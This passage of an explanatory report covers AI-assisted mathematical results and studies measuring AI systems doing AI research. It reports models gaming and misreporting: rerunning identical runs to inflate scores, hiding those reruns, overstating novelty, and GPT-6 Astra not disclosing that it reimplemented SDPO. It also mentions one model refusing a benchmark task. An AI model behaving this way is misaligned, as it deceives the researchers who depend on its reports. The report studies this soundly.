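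In March 2026, in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao said that people had since found new solutions to about 50 of Erdős's problems with AI assistance. Almost all of these problems had essentially no literature. Erdős had posed them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. This is straightforward recombination, but it succeeded mostly on problems that few people had seriously tried to solve.

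Tao also warned about selection bias. People post successes on social media and keep quiet about failures, but systematic studies found that an AI tool solved a given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. He knew of three attempts to run the best models on every problem, and none had produced another solution by AI alone. If the models had an independent 1% chance on each of the roughly 600 remaining problems, each attempt would have produced about six solutions. The 1% or 2% average evidently combined a few problems the models could solve with many on which they had almost no chance, however often they tried.

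### Problem 1196 in detail

One Erdős problem is simple enough to show how an imported technique can work. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, uses it as an example of a "lightning bolt", a small idea that connects expertise in two fields (Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, recorded after May 2026).

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. Each member *a* has the weight 1/(*a* ln *a*). Problem 1196 is to determine whether the weights in a primitive set always add up to at most 1, plus an error that shrinks to zero as the smallest allowed member grows. Jared Lichtman had proved a bound of about 1.40.

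According to Sanderson, the new idea was to use a Markov chain together with the von Mangoldt function Λ. A Markov chain is a random walk whose next step depends only on its current position. The von Mangoldt function is a standard tool for studying prime numbers. Λ(*q*) is ln *p* if *q* is a power of the prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The sum of Λ over all the divisors of a number is the logarithm of that number. For 12, the divisors where Λ is not zero are 2, 3 and 4, and ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 12.

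A proof built from these parts goes as follows:

1. Let a random walk move upwards from *n* to *n* × *q* with probability Λ(*q*) × ln *n* / (*q* × (ln *nq*)²).
2. Every number on the walk divides all the later ones. The walk can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set, and the probabilities of visiting the different members add up to at most 1.
3. Suppose the walk visits each smaller number *m* with probability 1/(*m* ln *m*). The probability that it reaches *a* by a step from *a*/*q* is then 1/((*a*/*q*) ln(*a*/*q*)) × Λ(*q*) ln(*a*/*q*) / (*q* (ln *a*)²), which simplifies to Λ(*q*)/(*a* (ln *a*)²).
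4. Adding this up over all the divisors *q* gives ln *a*/(*a* (ln *a*)²), or 1/(*a* ln *a*). This is exactly the weight of *a* in the problem.

The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so they cannot add up to more than 1. The error term arises because the walk has to start at *x* or above, so any step to *a* from a number below *x* is replaced by a chance of starting at *a*. These starting chances add up to slightly more than 1, and the excess vanishes as *x* grows. The step probabilities out of a large number add up to slightly less than 1, which is fine because the walk can stop.

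Random walks, Λ and primitive sets were all familiar. The choice of probabilities made them fit together, because most random walks would visit *a* with a probability unrelated to 1/(*a* ln *a*). Sanderson says that a specialist who heard the basic idea would know how to carry it out. The hard part was thinking of using random walks and Λ for this problem. Similarly, the models in the Priced Guidance tests had more trouble finding the right parts than joining them.

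### The unit-distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids contain distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways, so the count can grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the count stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

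An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, as Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. Its counterexample came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. Most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove Erdős right, and few specialists in this kind of geometry knew enough algebraic number theory to find the counterexample. The model could succeed without thinking more deeply than they did, because its training covered both fields and it was not biased toward proving Erdős right.

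In the conversation with Sanderson, Patel accepts the result as the kind of connection he had asked Amodei about in 2023. He notes that the model used known concepts and reasoned in ordinary language that mathematicians could follow. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who has often been sceptical about AI, also counts it among the AI results he finds impressive (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*).

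The next famous case is less clearly a combination of ideas. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). Another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting *x*². A map can be undone near any point where a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is nonzero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

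In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified it by the next morning. *Brute intelligence* quotes Tao as saying the example "appears like a massive miracle". Such a counterexample is a formula that happens to work. In Boden's terms it looks more exploratory than combinational, and it resembles AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, since the rules were fixed and a computer could test any candidate immediately.

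### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. In the proof, an outside force, which the prize rules allow, drives the fluid's speed to infinity in a finite time.

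OpenAI's system took 88 hours. It consisted of 10,000 agents (copies of a model working on parts of the task) and used millions of dollars' worth of computing power, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The agents also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and proved that the equations can break down without any outside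 force.

Besides credit, the dispute affects how strongly the proof suggests that OpenAI's system can choose a research direction. A researcher who learns which of 1,000 plausible approaches is working has received about ten bits of guidance, in the units of Priced Guidance, and may have been spared years of work on the others. If the system had such a hint, its proof is weaker evidence of that ability, though still a remarkable feat of execution. If it had no hint, it found a promising route at about the same time as two leading experts who were themselves using AI. The public statements don't establish whether it had one.

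A month earlier, Litt's *The End of Mathematics* (2026) had described some autonomous AI results as having a "last mile" flavour, because they completed a problem after deep recent work by other people. Such results are recombinations in which people have made most of the parts and brought them close together.

### OpenAI's 377 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, all written by an unreleased model, with solutions to 377 open questions from nearly every area of mathematics. OpenAI said it had checked about half of the results in Lean and had found no mistakes by the model, though it had found a few in the existing literature.

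Quanta Magazine also reports the number of attempts, which earlier announcements usually omitted. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%, compared with the 1% or 2% that Tao gave in March. The lists of problems differ and OpenAI chose its own, so this is only a rough sign of improvement. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That makes the release better evidence of superhuman research capability than the Navier–Stokes proof, because few mathematicians could settle an open question with so few resources.

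The release includes less detail about how the model produced the results. No person yet fully understands the collection, so nobody has sorted the results into new combinations, routine applications and new techniques. Ellenberg expects mathematicians to study the results and hopes they will find a lot of use for them. Tao, writing just before the release, objected to harvesting solutions in bulk. Mathematicians usually find further questions and methods while solving a problem, and he thinks that skipping that work leaves whole fields "much less fertile".

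His objection bears on Gwern's premise that each discovery becomes a building block for later ones. A proved theorem becomes one immediately, because any later proof can cite it. A technique within the proof helps only after a person or another system notices that it works elsewhere. If neither does, theorems accumulate much faster than methods.

Different systems also tend to find the same results. Litt describes three groups, at least two of them using AI, that produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously. OpenAI reproduced Alpöge's Jacobian counterexample with an internal model, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. Knowing that a problem is solvable may have helped in some of these cases. But if the leading models all solve the same problems, another laboratory adds far fewer independent attempts than its computing budget suggests.

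### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it to blocks within blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices, used in the same way, gives about 2.79. By then other methods had reached about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

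On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In October, OpenAI had published a method that achieves this exponent, and outside researchers have since proved that result independently. The November paper showed that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices with *n* = 10,000 takes about 3 billion operations at the earlier exponent of 2.37 and 1 billion at 2.25.

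This case is harder to explain as the reuse of a standard technique. In 2015, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the leading approach could never get below 2.3078. The October method got below that limit, so it must lie outside that class. Before November, nobody had shown that the exponent was above 2. These proofs went beyond the methods specialists had been refining for decades. What is new in them could still be a combination of tools from elsewhere, and specialists will need some time to work out whether it is.

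Nearly all the computation in AI training is matrix multiplication, but the theorem may not speed it up. A method with a lower exponent can have constant factors so large that it is faster only on matrices too big for any computer to hold, as was true of the methods with exponents near 2.37. AlphaEvolve's modest change to one piece of code did more for Gemini's training than a lower exponent with the same drawback would.

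### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below 1,000,000. The actual count is 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 here. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which that function equals zero.

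In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result about the zeta function while trying. Anthropic presented this result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, had already been worked through by human experts.

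On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had checked the proof with several programs and confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly. Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages.

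According to Pagel, such systems propose a strategy from the published literature, break the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one. Many attempts run in parallel, and some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. A mathematician frames the question and steers the work. The proof is therefore the work of a person and a machine, and it does not show what Claude would have done alone.

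In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on mathematics. He defined 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then had a program assign the files of five Lean proofs to those fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five. When one of its steps used another, the two came from different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share.

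Zador stresses that he is not a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic. A very long proof also has more room to touch many fields. If the steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and linked at random, about 92% of the links would cross between fields, far more than the 29% found. Most of the proof evidently consists of long stretches of work within single fields, joined at certain points, as one would expect of a human team with many specialists.

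According to Zador, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains some unknown connection between fields, and perhaps new techniques, though no one knows where. Both could be right, because nobody has read the whole proof. It shows that a system trained largely on human work can settle a question that no mathematician could answer for more than 160 years, but it isn't yet clear whether the system invented new concepts to do it.

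There may also be a human proof, by Alessandro Masullo of Stanford. *Riemann und die Maschine* (Aigner, 2026) reports that he had worked on it for twelve years, that reviewers had spent months checking it, and that it looked promising. If it holds up, a single person could solve the problem, and the machine mainly saved time.

### Forecasts by Tao, Litt and Sanderson

Specialists' forecasts help guard against hindsight bias because they record what looked hard before AI systems did it. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) describes how Litt changed his mind about a bet he made in March 2025. Litt gave his forecast for the Millennium problems in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, apparently around the end of 2025. Zador reports Tao's forecast of October 2026.

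| Who and when | Forecast or assessment | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Litt, March 2025 | 25% chance that by 2030 AI would autonomously write papers as good as the year's best, at a similar cost | In February 2026 he expected to lose the bet |
| Litt, around the end of 2025 | AI will solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years | OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, with its independence in dispute |
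| Tao, March 2026 | AI tools cannot build on partial progress | Hard to maintain after a proof of 17 million lines |
| Tao, March 2026 | People working with AI are a better route to the Riemann hypothesis than AI alone | Fits how Alpöge and Claude proved it |
| Sanderson, mid-2026 | Many more connections between fields over the next few years | Already happening within months |
| Litt, September 2026 | Models combine known techniques but struggle to build theories | Not clearly overtaken |
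| Tao, October 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis is beyond current AI, with progress perhaps around 2050 | Alpöge and Claude proved it five weeks later |

News reports became outdated just as quickly. In August, Scientific American could still write that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

Tao said in March that AI had made his own papers "richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper". He was adding more code, pictures and literature searches to them, but still did the hardest part with pen and paper. People often quote the remark as if it were about mathematics in general. He did also make a general claim, that AI systems excel at breadth and human experts at depth. At the time, he had not seen the tools take the next step when all the standard methods failed. He estimated that the typical paper in a top journal is about 80% existing methods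 and 20% new technique.

Later results have weakened the general claim but not quite refuted it. A system that settles the Riemann hypothesis has depth by any ordinary standard, but it may have reached that depth through enormous breadth, by trying known methods from many fields and linking the ones that worked. Tao had said in March that the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Zador is right that no new type was needed, the solution may have come from a new connection.

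Litt doubts that there is a sharp line between old and new techniques. In the Epoch AI interview, he said that a new technique is arguably a hundred things put together, and that putting them together takes time, among other things. On that view, better recombination gradually turns into what mathematicians call a new idea. Whether a technique that joins a hundred lemmas counts as recombination or invention again depends on which parts one lists.

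### What a proof checker does not reward

Sanderson distinguishes connecting two existing fields from "mountain building", his term for developing a new theory that changes how people think about a subject. His example is group theory. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied expressions such as *ab* + *cd*, which takes only three different values however one rearranges its four letters. He saw that this was why mathematicians could reduce equations of degree four to equations of degree three. No similar expression seemed to exist for degree five.

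Niels Henrik Abel later proved that no general formula for degree five exists. Évariste Galois went further and studied the symmetries themselves, but his papers were incomplete and reviewers rejected them. Joseph Liouville saw their value about 20 years later, and Camille Jordan set out the theory in something like its modern form roughly 20 years after that. Physicists used the theory to predict quarks in the twentieth century.

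A proof checker would have accepted Abel's proof, but it could not have given Galois extra credit for the better concept. RLVR has the same limitation when it rewards only correct answers. Sanderson suggests also rewarding systems for using smaller concepts that explain more, though he doesn't think this would be easy. Tao says the value of an idea depends partly on what people later do with it, so no one can grade it in isolation. It is therefore unsurprising that the clearest AI successes are answers to questions people had already posed. These successes don't show whether the systems are unable to build theories or have had little training in it.

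Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved mathematics problems, Pagel counts about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Many of the explanations so far involve ideas from several fields. But one year of data isn't enough to distinguish lasting growth from a rapid first pass through untried combinations. The count also leaves out failures. Even for OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems, we don't know how many attempts the model made at each or which problems the company left off the list, so the hit rate in the growth models remains unknown.

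Success in mathematics is limited evidence about AI research because mathematical results are easier to check. Confirming a proof that nobody had read took about a day, and an agent that proposes a thousand wrong lemmas wastes only computing time, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects them all. AI laboratories have no comparable way to check whether a new training method will work at full scale. Small tests would have understated the transformer's value, for example, whereas Google could time AlphaEvolve's code in isolation.

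## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

Some AI research can be checked within minutes, for example by timing a training script or scoring a small model. Automated systems have already beaten human experts on tasks like these. They have done much worse at inventing training methods or answering open questions, even though they managed nearly all the programming.

### Records on quickly scored tasks

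The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. AI agents can attempt this by running a loop much like AlphaEvolve's on the training code. If each test takes five minutes, one chip can try 288 changes a day. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at tasks of this kind. Agents from the company Prime Intellect beat them at training models of about GPT-2's level, and other agents beat them at using a weak model to train a stronger one.

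Another system, TTT-Discover, improved on the best human versions of a piece of AlphaFold's code by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best people's but better executed. Most human programs merged fewer of the calculation's steps into one operation.

People have also made deeper changes in the speedrun. In October 2024 a contestant introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers, which cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon adapts an old numerical method for matrices, so it too is arguably a recombination, but making the method work in training took original research. A loop that keeps only immediate gains may drop such an idea before it produces any. This could help explain a pattern the AI researcher Roberta Raileanu has described, in which automated systems plateau where people keep improving.

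### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test reads a research problem and describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then chooses its next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a common AI chip. The eight tasks include selecting training text, training small language models and making models resist malicious prompts.

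Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budget, but no AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with the expert by taking the lower of their two final scores and measuring how quickly the higher scorer reached it. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reaches in 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

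The average for Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would take about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to showing superhuman research capability, because both sides had the same problem, programmer and computing budget. But the 24 experts were split across eight tasks, so Opus 5.5 beat the best of only about three qualified people, who may not have been the best in their field. It also refused one task, though excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

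Jaffe and Sherburn then had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature for the origins of each submission and sort the submissions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of the experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Joins published components in a way not found in the literature | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
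| Invented | Has a structural component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 submissions sampled from 18 models counted as Invented. None of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs did either. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from better runs were Composed.

So the experts didn't invent anything either, and Opus 5.5 beat them at recombination. Components were better defined than in Thagard's study of 200 discoveries, since they counted as existing only if they appeared in published work. The result doesn't show that invention is unnecessary over longer periods, because 40 hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to develop a new component.

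The trend over time fits Raileanu's description of plateaus. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the expert have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible if extra computation brings little improvement late in a run. For example, if each doubling of computation adds 5 points to a score, a model that finishes 6 points ahead of the expert counts as about 2.3 times as efficient. Newer models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final lead over the expert grows more slowly.

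Newer models seem to plateau later. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still produced an improvement, compared with 21% of the older GPT-5's.

The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

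More thinking between experiments may partly make up for a shortage of computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at length before it could sit idle, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each run's earlier results. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum that random variation allows. Better predictions would ease the evaluation bottleneck because a laboratory could skip experiments whose results it can predict reliably.

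### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

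Any method with a gain similar to SDPO's would have counted, which makes the test fairer to unexpected ideas than Priced Guidance, where a model has to arrive at one particular idea.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains obtained outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

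Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that this would inflate their scores. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight identical runs will on average be about 1.4 points above the true level, so a useless method can look like a modest discovery. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. A person therefore had to check everything, which reduces the value of automating the work.

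Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly reimplementing SDPO, but its output did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. In a further test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still did not match the original result.

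In these failures, the models had the whole idea in front of them or in memory but had trouble making it work. Judging by its name, SDPO combines two older techniques, self-distillation and policy optimisation, so its developers may also have relied on recombination. The test therefore gives little support to the view that models fail because research requires conceptual invention. But it covers only one technique and a few runs, so it can't show how often a model would find something comparable.

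### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, had an agent write a paper on each, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the results as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips.

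The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

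The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own first approaches, so those ideas were not the main problem either. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent found that a few signals inside the model didn't reveal a shift in the data, and concluded that no such signal would. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

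A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think this may show a gap between AI's ability to generate research and its ability to check it, which reinforcement learning could exploit. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

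Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

Epoch AI has also tested models on more routine work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results by the standards it expects of human work and concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

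### Why the results differ

Newer models did better, but that is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.8 chose experiments about as well as experts in TasteVal (its compute multiplier of 0.84 was statistically indistinguishable from their 1), yet the reviewers rejected its papers.

TasteVal gives a model a problem to solve and a score for each attempt. The model only has to decide what to try next, and a bad choice wastes a few hours of computation. Epoch AI's test also supplied a score, but the model had to find a new method and get it to work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score that settled the question, so they had to decide what evidence would answer it, whether they had enough, and whether a negative result meant the idea was wrong or the test was too weak.

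Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their tasks to test how much it matters. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

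The benchmark in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) likewise leaves agents to develop their own experiments and measures of success. The paper reports that five models, given 12 hours and access to H100 chips, fell below the target on the 25 challenges.

Judging proposals before anyone carries them out is another skill. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. These preferences are an imperfect standard, both because researchers disagree and because the scores given to ideas in the studies by Si and colleagues often changed once someone had carried the ideas out.

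These are only a few of the skills involved. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current systems automate each one.

### Measurements inside the laboratories

Tests with fixed tasks can't show how much AI speeds up a working laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this at Anthropic. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

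The main measure is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

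*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

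That 80% is a judgement, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. According to METR's assessment (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-defined tasks, on which AI systems do best.

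Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided a line of code is worth as much as before. If output rose with the square root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

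Anthropic has also compared the next steps its models proposed in real research sessions with the steps the human researchers took. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the model's step was judged better in 50% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. This suggests that models contribute to the direction of the work as well as the coding, but proposing a good next step in a project that a person has framed is much less than devising a good project.

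Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's survey of how its staff used models gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

A randomised experiment avoids that difficulty. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot on one task with a clear score, and it didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

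OpenAI's best-known example is a single project in which, the company says, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a short prompt. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that Sol identified suitable settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. This is useful automated engineering, but running a training script doesn't require a new training method. Kirgis and colleagues note that the episode doesn't appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model.

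Measured progress has been steadiest in engineering. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this at 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, METR's researchers were finding such abilities harder to measure.

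### How far recombination reaches

AI systems could double a laboratory's pace of research without contributing any ideas. If engineering takes up 60% of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with AI systems that are excellent at engineering but mediocre at research, and also with systems that choose experiments better than people do.

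TasteVal is better evidence about recombination. It shows that combining published techniques can be enough to beat experts when the problem is fixed and the score is reliable and quick to compute. Much of AI research could take this form if laboratories define suitable scores. For instance, filtering training text, which Patel's study found very important, involves many small choices that a laboratory can test by training small models.

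The models in Epoch AI's test couldn't invent a method that matches SDPO, but probably not because recombination couldn't produce one. The models that knew SDPO did better than those that didn't, but still fell short. A system that can't get a known combination to work will also reject good new ones after a failed first attempt, as the agents of Kirgis and colleagues did with their best ideas. Running experiments more carefully would help in both cases, and training with a verifier might improve that skill.

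The evidence is weakest that AI systems can decide which questions are worth asking and when a finding is sound. Recombination can supply candidate questions, and the agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But in these tests, current models have not shown the judgement to choose among them, and there is no score that can be computed quickly to train that judgement.

It is also uncertain whether these results hold at larger scale. TasteVal's experiments ran on one chip, but some advantages grow with computing power, as the transformer's did over the network it replaced. A system that beats experts at choosing small experiments might therefore still choose the wrong results to scale up. None of these tests compared people and models on a training run large enough to find out.

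## Feedback models and forecasts of compounding progress

Even if a laboratory's AI systems could choose experiments better than any person, its progress could still slow, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Progress compounds only if better systems speed up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it. No laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI, so the evidence comes from simple models, past growth rates and forecasts.

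### The condition for compounding

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the hardware stayed the same. Software here includes training methods, model designs and data. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, or when the systems' abilities improve by an equally useful amount.

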